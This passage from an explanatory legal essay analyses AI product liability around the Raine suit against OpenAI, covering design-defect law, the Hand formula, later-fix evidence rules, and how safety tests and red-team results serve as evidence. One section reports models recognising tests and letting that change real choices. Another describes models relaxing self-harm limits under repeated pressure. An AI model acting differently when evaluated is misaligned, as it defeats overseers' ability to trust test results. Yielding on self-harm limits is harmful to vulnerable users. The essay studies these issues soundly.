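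A company can document all seven layers and still have a dangerous product. Eight state attorneys general who sued OpenAI in October 2026 accuse it of putting up a façade of safety, and their complaints describe some guardrails as easy to circumvent (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Design records alone cannot rebut that accusation, so OpenAI would also need logs and test results.

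### Reasonable alternative design

To prove a reasonable alternative design, a claimant identifies a change that was feasible when the company released the product and would have prevented or reduced the harm at an acceptable cost. The change must be specific enough for an expert to estimate its cost and judge whether it would have worked, such as "The assistant should have paused the chat after a second message describing a suicide attempt" rather than "The assistant should have been safer."

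California does not make claimants prove that a safer alternative was feasible, because under its risk-benefit test the company has to justify the design it chose. The Raines still argue in their *First Amended Complaint* that safer alternatives were "both feasible and obvious". They point to the refusal rule that OpenAI used to have and the kind of block it still uses for copyrighted material.

Focusing on particular features also helps claimants answer the objection that an assistant is not a product. Courts have started to ask whether the feature works like a traditional component or safety mechanism, according to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026). SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* reports that in March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features that harmed young users. The verdict is encouraging for the families suing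 OpenAI, although a negligence claim does not require a product.

In October 2026, OpenAI asked a Florida federal court to dismiss three suits over the Florida State University shooting, arguing that ChatGPT can't be considered a product, let alone a defective one (Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*).

### How the self-harm rules changed

The Raines' account of why OpenAI changed its rules is still only an allegation, but the rules they quote are OpenAI's own.

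Under OpenAI's July 2022 guidelines, ChatGPT was to refuse requests for inappropriate content, including self-harm, with a reply such as "I can't answer that". On 8 May 2024, five days before it launched GPT-4o, OpenAI replaced the guidelines with the Model Spec. Under the new rules for mental health topics, the assistant was to give users "a space" to "feel heard and understood", encourage them to seek support and offer crisis resources. It also "should not change or quit the conversation".

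OpenAI revised the Model Spec on 12 February 2025, two months before Adam died. According to the Raines, this version moved self-harm from the list of disallowed content to a section headed "Take extra care in risky situations". The revision kept the rule that the assistant "must not encourage or enable self-harm", and it changed the instruction that the assistant "should not" quit the conversation to "should never".

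The family says OpenAI made these changes to keep people talking. They also say the rules were contradictory, because ChatGPT had to refuse requests for help with self-harm but also "assume best intentions" and not ask users what they meant. They blame the rushed launch of GPT-4o, which they say left too little time to find such conflicts. If that is right, OpenAI's drafts of the rules, and any comments on them, should show whether anyone noticed the problem.

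The old rule may have been narrower than the Raines suggest. They describe it as a ban on "any discussion" of suicide, but the text they reproduce covers content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm. A boy who writes that life feels meaningless is not asking for such content. OpenAI also says it has trained models to respond supportively since early 2023, which suggests that ChatGPT stopped giving flat refusals more than a year before the published rule changed in May 2024. Training records and old logs could show whether it did. If OpenAI is right, the rule change is much less important.

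Adam began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024. In the family's main version of events, the refusal rule had been removed four months earlier, so his log cannot show how ChatGPT treated him under that rule. (Their strict liability claim instead dates the removal to February 2025.) The log does cover the periods before and after the February revision, and the Raines point out that his use rose from under an hour a day in December to nearly four hours by March. But some of that rise may have come before 12 February, and a lonely teenager might have used ChatGPT more and more even without the revision.

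There is a decent argument for the rule against quitting, because someone who has just admitted to feeling suicidal, perhaps for the first time, may take an abrupt refusal as another rejection. But an assistant that must never end or redirect a conversation has nothing else to try when support isn't working. A group of clinicians proposed something in between in a September 2025 open letter that the Raines cite. They wrote that ChatGPT should immediately tell the person that it is not human and cannot provide the support they need, and direct them to someone they trust or to a crisis line.

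The published rules cannot show why OpenAI made its choice. In a blog post, OpenAI says that its goal "isn't to hold people's attention" and that it works with more than 90 physicians, but the post describes that work in the present tense and does not establish that OpenAI consulted any of them before it adopted the 2024 wording. If clinicians did recommend the wording beforehand, their advice would be excellent evidence of care. An email about session length from the same week would be equally strong evidence for the family.

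### Flags without action, and the copyright comparison

The Raines' simplest design argument is that OpenAI could have responded to the 377 messages that the classifier allegedly flagged for self-harm by stopping the conversations, redirecting Adam or sending his messages to a human reviewer. They say no safeguard ever ended a conversation. They also say OpenAI's technology could analyse whole conversations and would have found Adam's increasing isolation, research into methods, practice attempts and farewells.

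The complaint does not make clear whether OpenAI already ran a session monitor in April 2025 or engineers would have had to build one. OpenAI's conduct looks much worse if it had a monitor and ignored it. Architecture diagrams and a list of the features running that month would show which was the case.

To show that ChatGPT could have stopped, the Raines compare how it handles self-harm with how it handles copyright. ChatGPT refuses to provide the full text of a book still in copyright, and it refused to make an image of a public figure for Adam because of its content policies. A company's explanation of its guardrails in one case can also become evidence against it in another. The Raines quote OpenAI's description, from a June 2025 hearing in the copyright litigation, of how it trains ChatGPT to stop before giving a harmful answer.

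The comparison is good evidence that OpenAI knew how to make ChatGPT refuse, but weaker evidence for a session cut-off. ChatGPT continued the conversation after refusing the image, inviting Adam to ask for something else. The quoted extract from the February 2025 list of disallowed content also does not mention copyright, although the Raines say the list covered it. A request for a named book is also easier to recognise than a suicidal crisis, which people often hint at or joke about.

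None of this helps OpenAI much with the messages in which Adam allegedly asked about a suicide method and got a technical answer. By then he had described his intentions many times. The best alternative design for the family to propose is probably a modest one, in which the model refuses to give the technical details but keeps talking to him and urges him to get help. OpenAI says it had already trained its models to do roughly that, so it could hardly call the design unreasonable. The dispute would then be about why the safeguard failed and whether a second one should have caught the reply.

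OpenAI's own explanation helps the family on that last point. The company says classifiers automatically block replies that go against the model's safety training, but that some content got through, usually because "the classifier underestimates the severity of what it's seeing". OpenAI was adjusting the thresholds. Changing a threshold is much easier than retraining a model, so the Raines can ask why OpenAI did not adjust them earlier.

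### Long conversations

In the same post, OpenAI wrote that as a conversation grows, "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". A model processes the earlier conversation each time it replies. One plausible explanation is that hundreds of intimate messages make the next reply more likely to match their tone, while the safety instructions become a small part of the model's input.

The phrase "we have learned over time" may be the most important part of the admission for a court, because OpenAI did not say when it learned this. The Raines argue that it found out either during testing before launch or in the months afterwards, and kept selling the product either way. An engineer's report of the problem from autumn 2024 would be among the most damaging documents in the case, but if the first report was made in June 2025, it came too late to help prove what OpenAI knew while Adam was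 alive.

The family uses the admission in two ways that are hard to reconcile. They cite it as proof of a defect, since ordinary consumers would not expect safety features to wear out during normal use. Elsewhere they call it a "distraction" from the removal of the refusal rule, and say ChatGPT often gave Adam no warning even in a first exchange. The safety features could have failed gradually in some conversations and immediately in others, but each kind of failure calls for a different alternative design. Better session monitoring would address the gradual failures, but only a better rule or better training would address a bad first reply.

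About a week after the admission, OpenAI said in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would introduce parental controls within a month and planned to send sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. It later described an updated GPT-5 as more than 95% reliable in longer conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*.

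OpenAI made the larger change in May 2026. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2026) describes training that helps ChatGPT recognize when earlier messages change the meaning of a later request. OpenAI also added "safety summaries", short factual notes about warning signs from previous chats. A separate model writes them, and ChatGPT uses them only when there is a serious safety concern. OpenAI reports that safe replies in its long test conversations about suicide improved by 50%, but this figure does not show how often ChatGPT still fails.

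The summaries are also a new kind of evidence. If a summary showed that a user had described a suicide attempt the week before asking a question, OpenAI would find it very hard to argue that its system treated the question as innocent. But OpenAI keeps the summaries only for a limited time.

### The Hand formula

A feasible safeguard can still cost more than it is worth. American lawyers often weigh this with a formula from the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), an appeal about a barge that sank in New York Harbor. In January 1944 the *Anna C* broke loose and drifted into a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in the barge. Nearby tugs had pumps and could have kept it afloat, but nobody knew it was leaking because the bargee who looked after it had been ashore for 21 hours.

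Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner should have had someone on board. He wrote that the answer depended on the probability of an accident (P), the size of the resulting loss (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who omits a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

He held that the owner should have kept a bargee aboard during working hours in daylight, and cut its compensation for the sinking.

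In an invented example, ten million people a year discuss suicide with an AI company's assistant. A session monitor would cost $20 million a year and prevent five deaths, which the court values at $13 million each. Few precautions remove a risk entirely, so P here is the amount by which the monitor lowers the risk, or one in two million for each user. P × L is then $6.50 per user, and B, the cost of the monitor, is $2 per user. The company would spend $20 million to avoid $65 million in losses, so it ought to buy the monitor.

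The result depends heavily on P. If the monitor prevented only one death, the avoided loss would be $13 million and the company could reasonably do without it. The monitor would break even at about one and a half deaths prevented. The burden can also be much larger than the engineering cost, because the monitor burdens users when it interrupts harmless conversations.

| Invented scenario | Loss avoided (P × L) | Burden (B) | Precaution owed? |
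|---|---|---|---|
| Prevents five deaths | $65 million | $20 million | Yes |
| Prevents one death | $13 million | $20 million | No |
| Prevents five deaths but interrupts 30 million harmless chats, at $1 each | $65 million | $50 million | Yes |
| The same, at $2 each | $65 million | $80 million | No |
| Interruptions cost $1 each, and two other users die after the assistant cuts them off | $39 million | $50 million | No |

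Guardrails can burden harmless users, such as novelists, nurses, or grieving people who want to talk about a brother's suicide. Altman wrote in an October 2025 post, which the Raines reproduce, that restrictions had made ChatGPT "less useful/enjoyable to many users who had no mental health problems". But when OpenAI tested its safety summaries on everyday chats in 2026, it found no meaningful user preference between replies written with and without them. A company with a result like that would struggle to argue that the burden was large.

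A company can also reserve strict monitoring for users at higher risk. Hand noted that the danger from an unattended barge increases when a storm threatens or the harbour is crowded. Similarly, when a user has described several suicide attempts, P may be high enough to justify an expensive precaution, such as human review, for that user alone. Of Adam's messages, 23 allegedly scored above 90%. If the live system produced those scores, those messages would have crossed even a threshold set high enough to spare nearly all harmless users.

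The formula makes the argument clearer but doesn't supply the numbers. P is the hardest to estimate, since nobody can count the deaths a safeguard would have prevented. The company's own estimates from the time will often be the best available. Writing them down carries some risk, because jurors may recoil from a spreadsheet that puts a price on users' lives. But an honest calculation that led the company to pay for the safeguard is good evidence of care.

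### Industry custom

A company may answer that no competitor had the missing safeguard either. Hand (1932) dealt with that argument in *The T. J. Hooper*, a case about weather radios on tugboats. Two tugs were towing coal barges from Norfolk to New York in March 1928 when a gale sank a barge from each tow. Neither tug had a working radio receiver. Four other tows had taken shelter after at least some of their masters got the forecast.

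Only one tug company supplied radio receivers to its crews, so the owners of the lost tows had followed ordinary practice. Judge Hand still held them liable, reasoning that courts decide what care requires and that a whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". Lawyers still quote this passage, which is reproduced in Whitney's *The T.J. Hooper*, a teaching summary of the case.

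This is the natural reply to a concern about *Walters* raised on Eric Goldman's blog, that OpenAI compared well with an industry whose standards it largely sets. Being ahead of other developers is good evidence of care, but it would not excuse omitting a cheap and effective safeguard that all of them lacked.

Still, Hand thought that common practice is reasonable in most cases, and in *Carroll Towing* he accepted that custom might decide whether a bargee had to stay aboard at night. The radio was an easy case because receivers were cheap and reasonably reliable. A classifier that gives a zero score to a photograph like Adam's last one is less reliable and less obviously worth having. If some developers were already pausing or reviewing such conversations in early 2025, claimants could cite Hand's point that "when some have thought a device necessary", a court can say that the others were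 "too slack", though they would need the kind of expert that Walters lacked.

### Later fixes as evidence

Jurors who hear that a company added a safeguard a month after a death may conclude that the company should have added it earlier. In federal court, the Federal Rules of Evidence's *Rule 407. Subsequent Remedial Measures* prevents claimants from using a later fix to prove negligence, a design defect or the need for a warning. The official comment on a similar state rule, in Tennessee Courts' *Article IV. Relevance*, gives the usual reason, which is that manufacturers should be able to improve their designs without fear of creating damaging evidence.

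The rule has exceptions. A claimant may use the fix to contradict a witness, or to show that a precaution was feasible if the company disputes that. Suppose OpenAI told a federal jury that nobody could track risk across separate conversations in 2025. The claimant could then ask the judge to admit the 2026 safety summaries. OpenAI could keep them out by conceding that such tracking was feasible, but that would concede a large part of what she needs to prove about her alternative design.

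What counts as a fix is also unclear. *Limiting Limited Liability* (McQuillan, 2023) criticises the rule for not defining the measures it covers, which has led judges to read it differently. Parental controls seem to be covered if they came after the injury. The sentence about safety training degrading is harder to classify, because it describes a weakness in the existing product but appears in a post about improvements. Claimants will call it an admission, and OpenAI will probably say it is part of the fix.

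California's rule is narrower. Section 1151 of its Evidence Code excludes evidence of later fixes when it is offered to prove negligence or culpable conduct. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the state's supreme court held that the section does not apply to strict liability. The manufacturer had switched from aluminium to iron for a gearbox after an accident. The court doubted that a mass producer would leave a product dangerous, and risk many more lawsuits, to keep evidence of one improvement from a jury.

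The reasoning seems to apply to a company with hundreds of millions of users, which has strong reasons to fix a dangerous assistant regardless of the rules of evidence. The Raines allege both strict liability and negligence, so a judge could admit the later safeguards as evidence on strict liability and tell jurors to ignore them on negligence, though jurors may find that difficult.

Both rules cover only measures taken after the injury. OpenAI introduced the parental controls after Adam Raine's death but before any injury in 2026, so someone hurt in 2026 could use them to show what OpenAI already knew and to ask why they had not been enough.

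Suits over the Connecticut murder-suicide are pending in both state and federal court in California, so they could show how the two systems differ in practice. A federal jury might never hear about the safeguards OpenAI added afterwards unless the company disputes that they were feasible or a witness's testimony makes them admissible. A state jury deciding whether the same version of ChatGPT was defective could hear about all of them.

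## The company's own tests and red-team results

A company's test results are usually the best evidence of whether it checked that its assistant behaved as intended, and of what it knew when it released the product. An *evaluation* is a repeatable test that scores a model's replies against set criteria. In *red-teaming*, people or other models deliberately try to make the system fail. Developers publish some of the results in *system cards*, the documents that accompany new models, but a court would want the files behind the published scores.

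### What a test file should contain

Suppose again that the hardware shop tested its assistant on 200 questions about mixing products and got three dangerous answers. These numbers prove little unless the file also records how the shop got them and what it did next.

| Entry | In the shop's file (invented) | Why a court would want it |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Advice that would lead a customer to make a toxic gas | A test of something else, such as prices, is no evidence about this danger |
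| Test set | All 200 questions, and how staff chose them | Easy questions produce good scores |
| Grader and its error rate | A language model, which passed one in ten of the answers a chemist called dangerous | A lenient grader hides failures |
| Version | The model, system prompt and filter settings on 3 March | The injured customer may have used a different version |
| Pass mark | No dangerous answers, set on 20 February | Staff could not have lowered the standard to fit the result |
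| Result | Three dangerous answers, saved in full | The other side's expert can grade them again |
| Decision | Delay the launch, add a filter and retest | It shows what the shop did with its knowledge |
| Signature | The head of online sales, 5 March | It identifies the witness who must explain the decision |

If a company doesn't set a pass mark before testing, almost any score can look good enough afterwards. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, makes this complaint about the biological-weapons tests of a recent model from Anthropic, which develops Claude. The scores rose, and Anthropic decided that they had not reached its next danger threshold. Mowshowitz agreed but wanted to know what score would have reached it. The same question applies to self-harm tests. A company that sets a mark of 99% and launches at 97% gives claimants an argument that it broke its own standard. But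 American courts generally treat a breach of internal rules as evidence of negligence at most, and a written reason for the exception would help the company.

Employees who sign off on testing can be sued along with the company. The Raines have sued up to ten unnamed OpenAI employees who they allege took part in cutting tests short, and they plan to add the names once they learn them.

### What the published scores show

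OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published two months after the Raines sued, reports a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. An updated GPT-5 behaved as OpenAI wanted in 91% of them, according to an automated grader, compared with 77% for the previous version. Clinicians also reviewed 630 replies and found 52% fewer undesired answers from the new model than from GPT-4o, the model in the Raine case.

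OpenAI can cite the 91% pass rate as evidence that it measured the problem and reduced it. A claimant would point out that OpenAI released the model knowing it had failed in roughly one in eleven of these conversations. OpenAI says it chose conversations likely to produce bad replies, so the failure rate does not represent ordinary use. That is a fair point about the average user, but the lawsuits concern conversations that were not typical.

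The clinicians agreed with each other on only 71% to 77% of replies, so on about one reply in four, a claimant could find a qualified psychiatrist who disagrees with the company's psychiatrist. OpenAI's written guide to good and bad replies would be important evidence because it would show which view the company took before anyone sued and which experts it asked.

A score also covers only the version that the company tested. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says the company deployed the update on 3 October 2025, so the 91% is not evidence about ChatGPT's earlier outputs. Sometimes the older model's score is more useful. OpenAI's December 2025 card for GPT-5.2 reports that the reasoning version avoided unsafe output in 91.5% of hard mental health conversations, up from 68.4% for GPT-5.1. On self-harm, the improvement was much smaller, from 93.7% to 96.3%. Someone harmed by GPT-5.1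 would want to know when OpenAI first saw the 68.4% score and who decided to keep the model on sale.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) includes tests on conversations about self-harm and violence in which typically no single message reveals the danger. OpenAI reports significant gains on all of these tests, and results at least as good as those of the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, across its safety evaluations. It ran its main safety tests on the model alone, without ChatGPT's filters and other safeguards, but ran the tests for teenagers with the protections for under-18s switched on. Testing the model alone probably makes the product look less safe than it is. However, if classifiers flagged messages in Adam Raine's conversations and no action followed, a test without them may closely reflect the product he used.

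Published results can also be wrong. Nineteen days after releasing the Astra card, OpenAI corrected the scores from HealthBench, its test of answers to health questions, because it had set up the earlier run incorrectly. Both versions are worth keeping because, in a suit over medical advice the model gave during those weeks, the first would show what OpenAI believed when it launched the model, and the second would be better evidence of how the model performed.

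Google has published less that a claimant could use. Its November 2025 model card for Gemini 3 Pro gave content-safety results as changes from the previous model instead of pass rates. A family suing Google could learn from the card whether the newer model did better, but would need discovery to find out how often either model failed.

### One message or a whole conversation

Anthropic tests how Claude responds to a single message about suicide or self-harm, with no earlier conversation. It also runs longer tests, in which its policy experts write a character, aims and tactics for an imaginary user, and another Claude model plays the part. A conversation passes only if the tested model behaves appropriately throughout. Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with different safeguards, gives these results for self-harm:

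| Model | Single messages, API | Whole conversations, API | Whole conversations, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 99.30% | 60% (±14) | 94% (±7) |
| Opus 5 | 99.28% | 69% (±9) | 90% (±9) |
| Sonnet 5 | 98.80% | 63% (±10) | 90% (±6) |
| Fable 5 | 99.34% | 58% (±14) | 100% |

A company that tested only single messages could truthfully report that its model was safe more than 99% of the time without knowing that four in ten of its longer conversations went wrong.

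Longer conversations give the model more chances to fail, which explains part of the gap. If each reply had an independent 0.7% chance of failing, a conversation with 20 replies would go wrong about 13% of the time. Reaching 40% would take more than 70 replies, so length alone may not explain the difference. The simulated user in the longer tests also keeps pushing, and Anthropic's reviewers, describing tests across several subjects, noted that the model sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. The longer tests also look for milder faults, such as agreeing that self-harm can bring relief, so a 40% failure rate does not mean that the model gave dangerous instructions in 40% of conversations. An expert would have to read the failures to find out how many were serious.

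The Raines also contrast tests of isolated messages with tests of whole conversations. A jury could learn very little from single-message tests about someone who used ChatGPT as heavily as Adam did.

The difference between the last two columns matters most to shops and other deployers. On the API, Anthropic tested the bare model. On claude.ai, its own consumer site, it added a system prompt with instructions about self-harm, and Fable 5.1's score rose from 60% to 94%. A deployer that licenses the model and writes no such instructions may be offering its customers a model that scores closer to 60%. Anthropic encourages companies that use the API to apply comparable safeguards. If both companies were sued, that advice would help Anthropic, and a deployer that ignored it would have trouble explaining why.

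The margins of error are wide. If they are conventional 95% margins, ±14 points corresponds to about 50 independent conversations, and the test can't distinguish Fable 5.1's 60% from Mythos 5's 54%. Scores for the same model also differ between system cards. Fable 5 scored 96% on claude.ai in Anthropic's July card for Opus 5 and 100% in the September card. Anthropic attributes such differences to routine updates of its tests, which is a good reason to keep each version of the test set. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, also from September, describes that model's mental health results as comparable to Opus 5's.

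Red-teamers also test whether a model holds up against repeated attempts. In one of OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, an automated attacker adjusts its approach after each answer, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in a set number of attempts. A model that gives way in 1% of independent attempts would fail 63% of the time against an attacker with 100 tries. In a dispute like the one over Tumbler Ridge, the result of such a test would be more useful than a refusal rate.

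Tests on long conversations can also help show causation. For its worst-case tests, OpenAI typically takes very long conversations that already contain bad replies from earlier models and checks what the new model writes next. An expert in the Raine case could similarly run a stretch of Adam's log many times on the version of GPT-4o Adam used, with and without the safeguard his parents say was missing. If the dangerous reply appeared in 80 of 100 runs without the safeguard and in two of 100 with it, the family would have strong evidence that omitting the safeguard made the reply more likely.

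### Models that recognise a test

Even a long, realistic test may mislead if the model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested. Anthropic looks for this in its general audits of behaviour, using tools that read a model's internal states. In 43% of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, a grader concluded that the model had treated the situation as a test and let that affect a real choice. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that Anthropic says little about how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

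These were not self-harm tests, so the 43% doesn't measure the error in the self-harm scores. But a claimant's expert could fairly ask whether a good score reflects how the model treats customers. A company can answer by measuring the failure rate in live conversations, with users' details removed, and comparing it with the rate in tests.

### What a clean result leaves open

Six days after publishing the Astra card, OpenAI added a caution that, in its tests of whether the model stays within its instructions, "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". A simple formula shows how much a test with no failures does establish.

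Suppose a company runs 3,000 test conversations about self-harm and finds no dangerous reply. If the true failure rate is p, and the conversations are independent, the chance of n passes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians conventionally rule out any rate that would produce such a clean run less than 5% of the time, which they call 95% confidence. The highest rate they cannot rule out is the solution to

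(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, this is very close to p = 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The 3 gives the approximation its name, the *rule of three*. With 3,000 clean trials, the failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000, which would mean 1,000 dangerous replies in a million such conversations. The company would need three million clean trials to rule out a rate above one in a million.

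The result is an upper limit and not an estimate, so a lawyer who told a jury that the company had "accepted" 1,000 dangerous replies would be misusing it. The true rate might be zero. The limit also depends on assumptions that favour the company:

- If the 3,000 conversations are 30 scripts with small changes of wording, the useful number of trials may be closer to 30, and the limit closer to 1 in 10.
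- If the grader catches only 80% of dangerous replies, the limit rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 800.
- If real users behave in ways that no tester imagined, the limit does not apply to them at all.

This weakens the shop's retest. After the shop added a filter, its 200 questions drew no dangerous answers, but by the rule of three the failure rate could still be as high as 1.5%, the same rate as in the first test. The rerun shows only that the shop fixed the three questions it knew about. To show that it had fixed the underlying problem, the shop would need to test new questions, preferably a few thousand. An automated grader makes this possible with little effort, so the shop would have little excuse for stopping at 200.

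### The launch of GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. In the *First Amended Complaint*, the Raines allege that Altman knowingly accelerated the launch "while deliberately bypassing critical safety protocols". They also allege that unnamed employees shortened the safety tests and overrode recommendations to delay, and that unnamed investors pushed for an early release. They plead all this "upon information and belief", the usual wording for facts that claimants have reason to suspect but did not witness.

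Some support for the allegation comes from outside the lawsuit. In July 2024, more than a year before the Raines sued, The Washington Post reported complaints from OpenAI employees that the company had squeezed the tests into a single week. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had not cut corners on safety, though the launch had been stressful for its teams. Both statements could be true if OpenAI ran all the planned tests but had no time to act on the results.

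A week may be long enough for automated tests, which can run thousands of conversations overnight. Human red-teamers need more time because they look for failures nobody has thought of, and engineers then need time to fix them. The test plan from before the company set the launch date would be the most useful document here. If it listed long conversations about self-harm and the final report omitted them, the Raines could show which tests the company dropped in its hurry to launch.

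The Raines would still have trouble proving causation. Adam died eleven months after the launch, and OpenAI updated GPT-4o in the meantime. His parents would have to show that fuller tests would have revealed the failure that affected him, and that a careful company would then have fixed it or held the model back. The test files for the later updates may therefore matter more than those for the launch. If OpenAI tested none of the updates with long conversations about self-harm, the Raines could argue from the Hand formula, since the burden of running such tests would have been tiny.

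The eight state attorneys general who sued OpenAI in October 2026 accuse the company more broadly of rushing from one release to the next without enough safety testing. Bernard and Hendrix report that the complaints cite warnings from whistleblowers and other internal watchdogs. Iowa also makes a separate claim about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents, which suggests that a company can be sued over its testing methods as well as for testing too little.

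### When red-team reports stay secret

Two American rules can let a company withhold a red-team report from its opponent in a lawsuit. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications in which a client seeks or receives legal advice. The work-product rule covers documents that a party or its representatives prepare because they expect litigation. An opponent can sometimes still get the factual parts of those documents by showing that it has a substantial need for them and no reasonable substitute.

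A company can't make test results secret by copying a lawyer on them. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court protected what employees told the company's lawyers, but not the underlying facts. An engineer who knows that the model failed a test in March has to admit it if asked under oath, even if the only written account is in a memo to counsel.

When a document has both business and legal purposes, federal courts in California ask which was the primary one. Engineers test a model before launch mainly to decide whether it is ready, so the company will usually have to hand over the reports of those tests. It will have a much stronger argument for keeping a report secret if its lawyers received a letter from a dead user's family and commissioned the test to advise on the family's claim.

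Data breach cases are the closest guide to whether a company must disclose an investigation its lawyers requested. In 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered Capital One to disclose a security firm's report on a breach, although the bank's outside lawyers had formally requested the work. The firm already had a contract to do much the same job for the bank, which had also shared the report with about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountants. Target had succeeded in resisting disclosure in a Minnesota court in 2015 because it ran two investigations, one for ordinary business reasons, to learn what had happened, and another to help its lawyers defend it. After a death, an AI company could likewise have one team reproduce and fix the failure and another test theories for the lawyers.

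A company can't show a jury that it took care by relying on tests it refuses to disclose. If it deliberately discloses the favourable part of a privileged file, a federal judge can order it to produce the rest on the same subject if fairness requires it. OpenAI won *Walters* by explaining its work on errors, and most defendants in negligence cases will want to do the same, so routing all testing through lawyers would be unwise. If the company is worried about revealing trade secrets or a working method of attack, a court can restrict who sees the report without keeping it from the claimant.

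### Does liability discourage testing?

Companies and their lawyers sometimes argue that liability punishes careful companies, because looking for problems creates evidence that the company knew about them. The argument has some merit. California allows punitive damages, beyond compensation, for conscious disregard of other people's safety. If a company launches an assistant after a bad test result, the test report could turn an ordinary negligence case into one for punitive damages. Federal Rule of Evidence 407, which limits the use of later fixes as evidence, offers little protection, because federal courts have mostly held that it does not cover the investigation leading to a fix. So if a company tests its assistant after an accident and then fixes it, the jury may hear about the test but not the fix.

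But a company gains much less by avoiding tests than it might seem. In negligence, failing to run a cheap test for an obvious danger can itself be the breach. The company could also have no evidence that it took care, as happened to Air Canada.

OpenAI's actions after the Raines sued do not fit the argument either. In the October 2025 post, it added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to the standard tests for future models, and published scores that claimants can quote. Publicity and pressure from regulators may explain these changes as well as the lawsuits do, and one company is a small sample. Still, OpenAI's response suggests that a company can expand its testing while facing the threat of liability.

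The argument is more convincing when applied to what people write down. Staff who expect a lawyer to read their messages may report a failure by telephone, or describe it as an "area for improvement". The written record is then less useful to the engineers who have to fix the problem, and outsiders can't easily tell that this has happened. Some legislatures have responded with defences for companies that test and correct their systems. Judges could also help by telling juries that finding a fault is part of taking care, and that what matters is what the company did next.

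### NIST and ISO 42001

Many companies say they follow the AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023. The framework is voluntary, and NIST does not certify compliance. Its four parts are govern, map, measure and manage. Several of its items correspond to entries in a good test file. Under the framework, organisations should document how much risk they will tolerate, record their test sets and metrics, test under conditions similar to real use, and decide whether deployment should go ahead.

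Companies can be certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023. An outside auditor checks whether the company has a working system for managing AI, with policies, named responsibilities, risk assessments and regular reviews. The certificate is evidence that somebody at the company was responsible for the risk and that a process existed. It does not show that a particular assistant was safe, because the auditor assesses the management system, not the assistant's replies. A certificate's scope may also leave out the product that caused the harm. If the shop's certificate covers only its stock-forecasting software, it is not useful evidence in the bleach case.

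In negligence, following a respected standard is good but not conclusive evidence of care because, as Judge Hand reasoned in *The T. J. Hooper*, a whole industry may lag behind. Following a standard is less useful against a claim of defective design. The California Supreme Court held in *Kim v. Toyota* (2018) that evidence of industry custom may be relevant to the balance of a design's risks and benefits, but that a manufacturer can't use such evidence simply to show that it behaved reasonably. Some state laws give more weight to following the NIST framework.

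Claiming to follow a standard can also backfire. If the shop advertises on its website that it follows the NIST framework, but discovery turns up no record of how much risk the shop would tolerate, the claimant can use the framework as a list of what the shop promised and did not do.

### What insurers ask for

Some insurers have decided not to cover this risk. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy forms for much of the American market, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability insurance. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and wrongs such as defamation if they arise from generative AI. If the shop's insurer had added it to the policy, the shop itself would have to pay for the customer's two nights in hospital. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted an even broader exclusion, which applies to almost any use of AI, for policies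 that protect directors and professionals.

Other insurers sell cover but want test results first. Armilla, a Canadian company that arranges insurance through Lloyd's of London, launched a policy in 2025 for losses from AI tools that perform worse than expected. Armilla assesses the model's performance at the start, and the policy pays only if performance later falls below that level. Settling a claim would require a record of the model version, the test set and the original score. If a model failed 5% of the time at the start and still does, the policy would presumably pay nothing for those failures, even if one seriously hurt someone.

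In an American federal court, a claimant can't use the fact that a company was or wasn't insured to prove negligence. That rule doesn't cover the tests the company sent to its insurer, and she can ask for them in discovery. A letter from the insurer refusing cover because the assistant handled self-harm badly would be useful evidence that the company had been warned, if the judge admitted it for that purpose.

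What a company tells its insurer about its testing can also affect its coverage. In 2022 Travelers asked a federal court to cancel a cyber insurance policy because the policyholder had allegedly misstated its use of multi-factor authentication, an extra login check. The policyholder agreed to the cancellation. A shop that tells its insurer it tests its assistant for dangerous advice, but has no test records, could likewise lose its coverage when an injured customer sues.

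## Independent experiments and usage statistics

Anyone can question a public assistant and count the dangerous answers, without waiting for discovery. Researchers, campaigners and journalists have done so, and OpenAI has estimated how many of its users are in distress. Claimants can use such figures to argue that the harm was foreseeable. Proving causation with them is harder, because a claimant must show both that the assistant is capable of causing this kind of harm (*general causation*) and that it did so in the claimant's case (*specific causation*).

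General causation is simple in the bleach case, since nobody disputes that chlorine gas damages lungs. It is much more contested whether an assistant's replies can cause a suicide or a delusion, and researchers have mostly measured what assistants write rather than its effects on readers.

### Thirty questions about suicide

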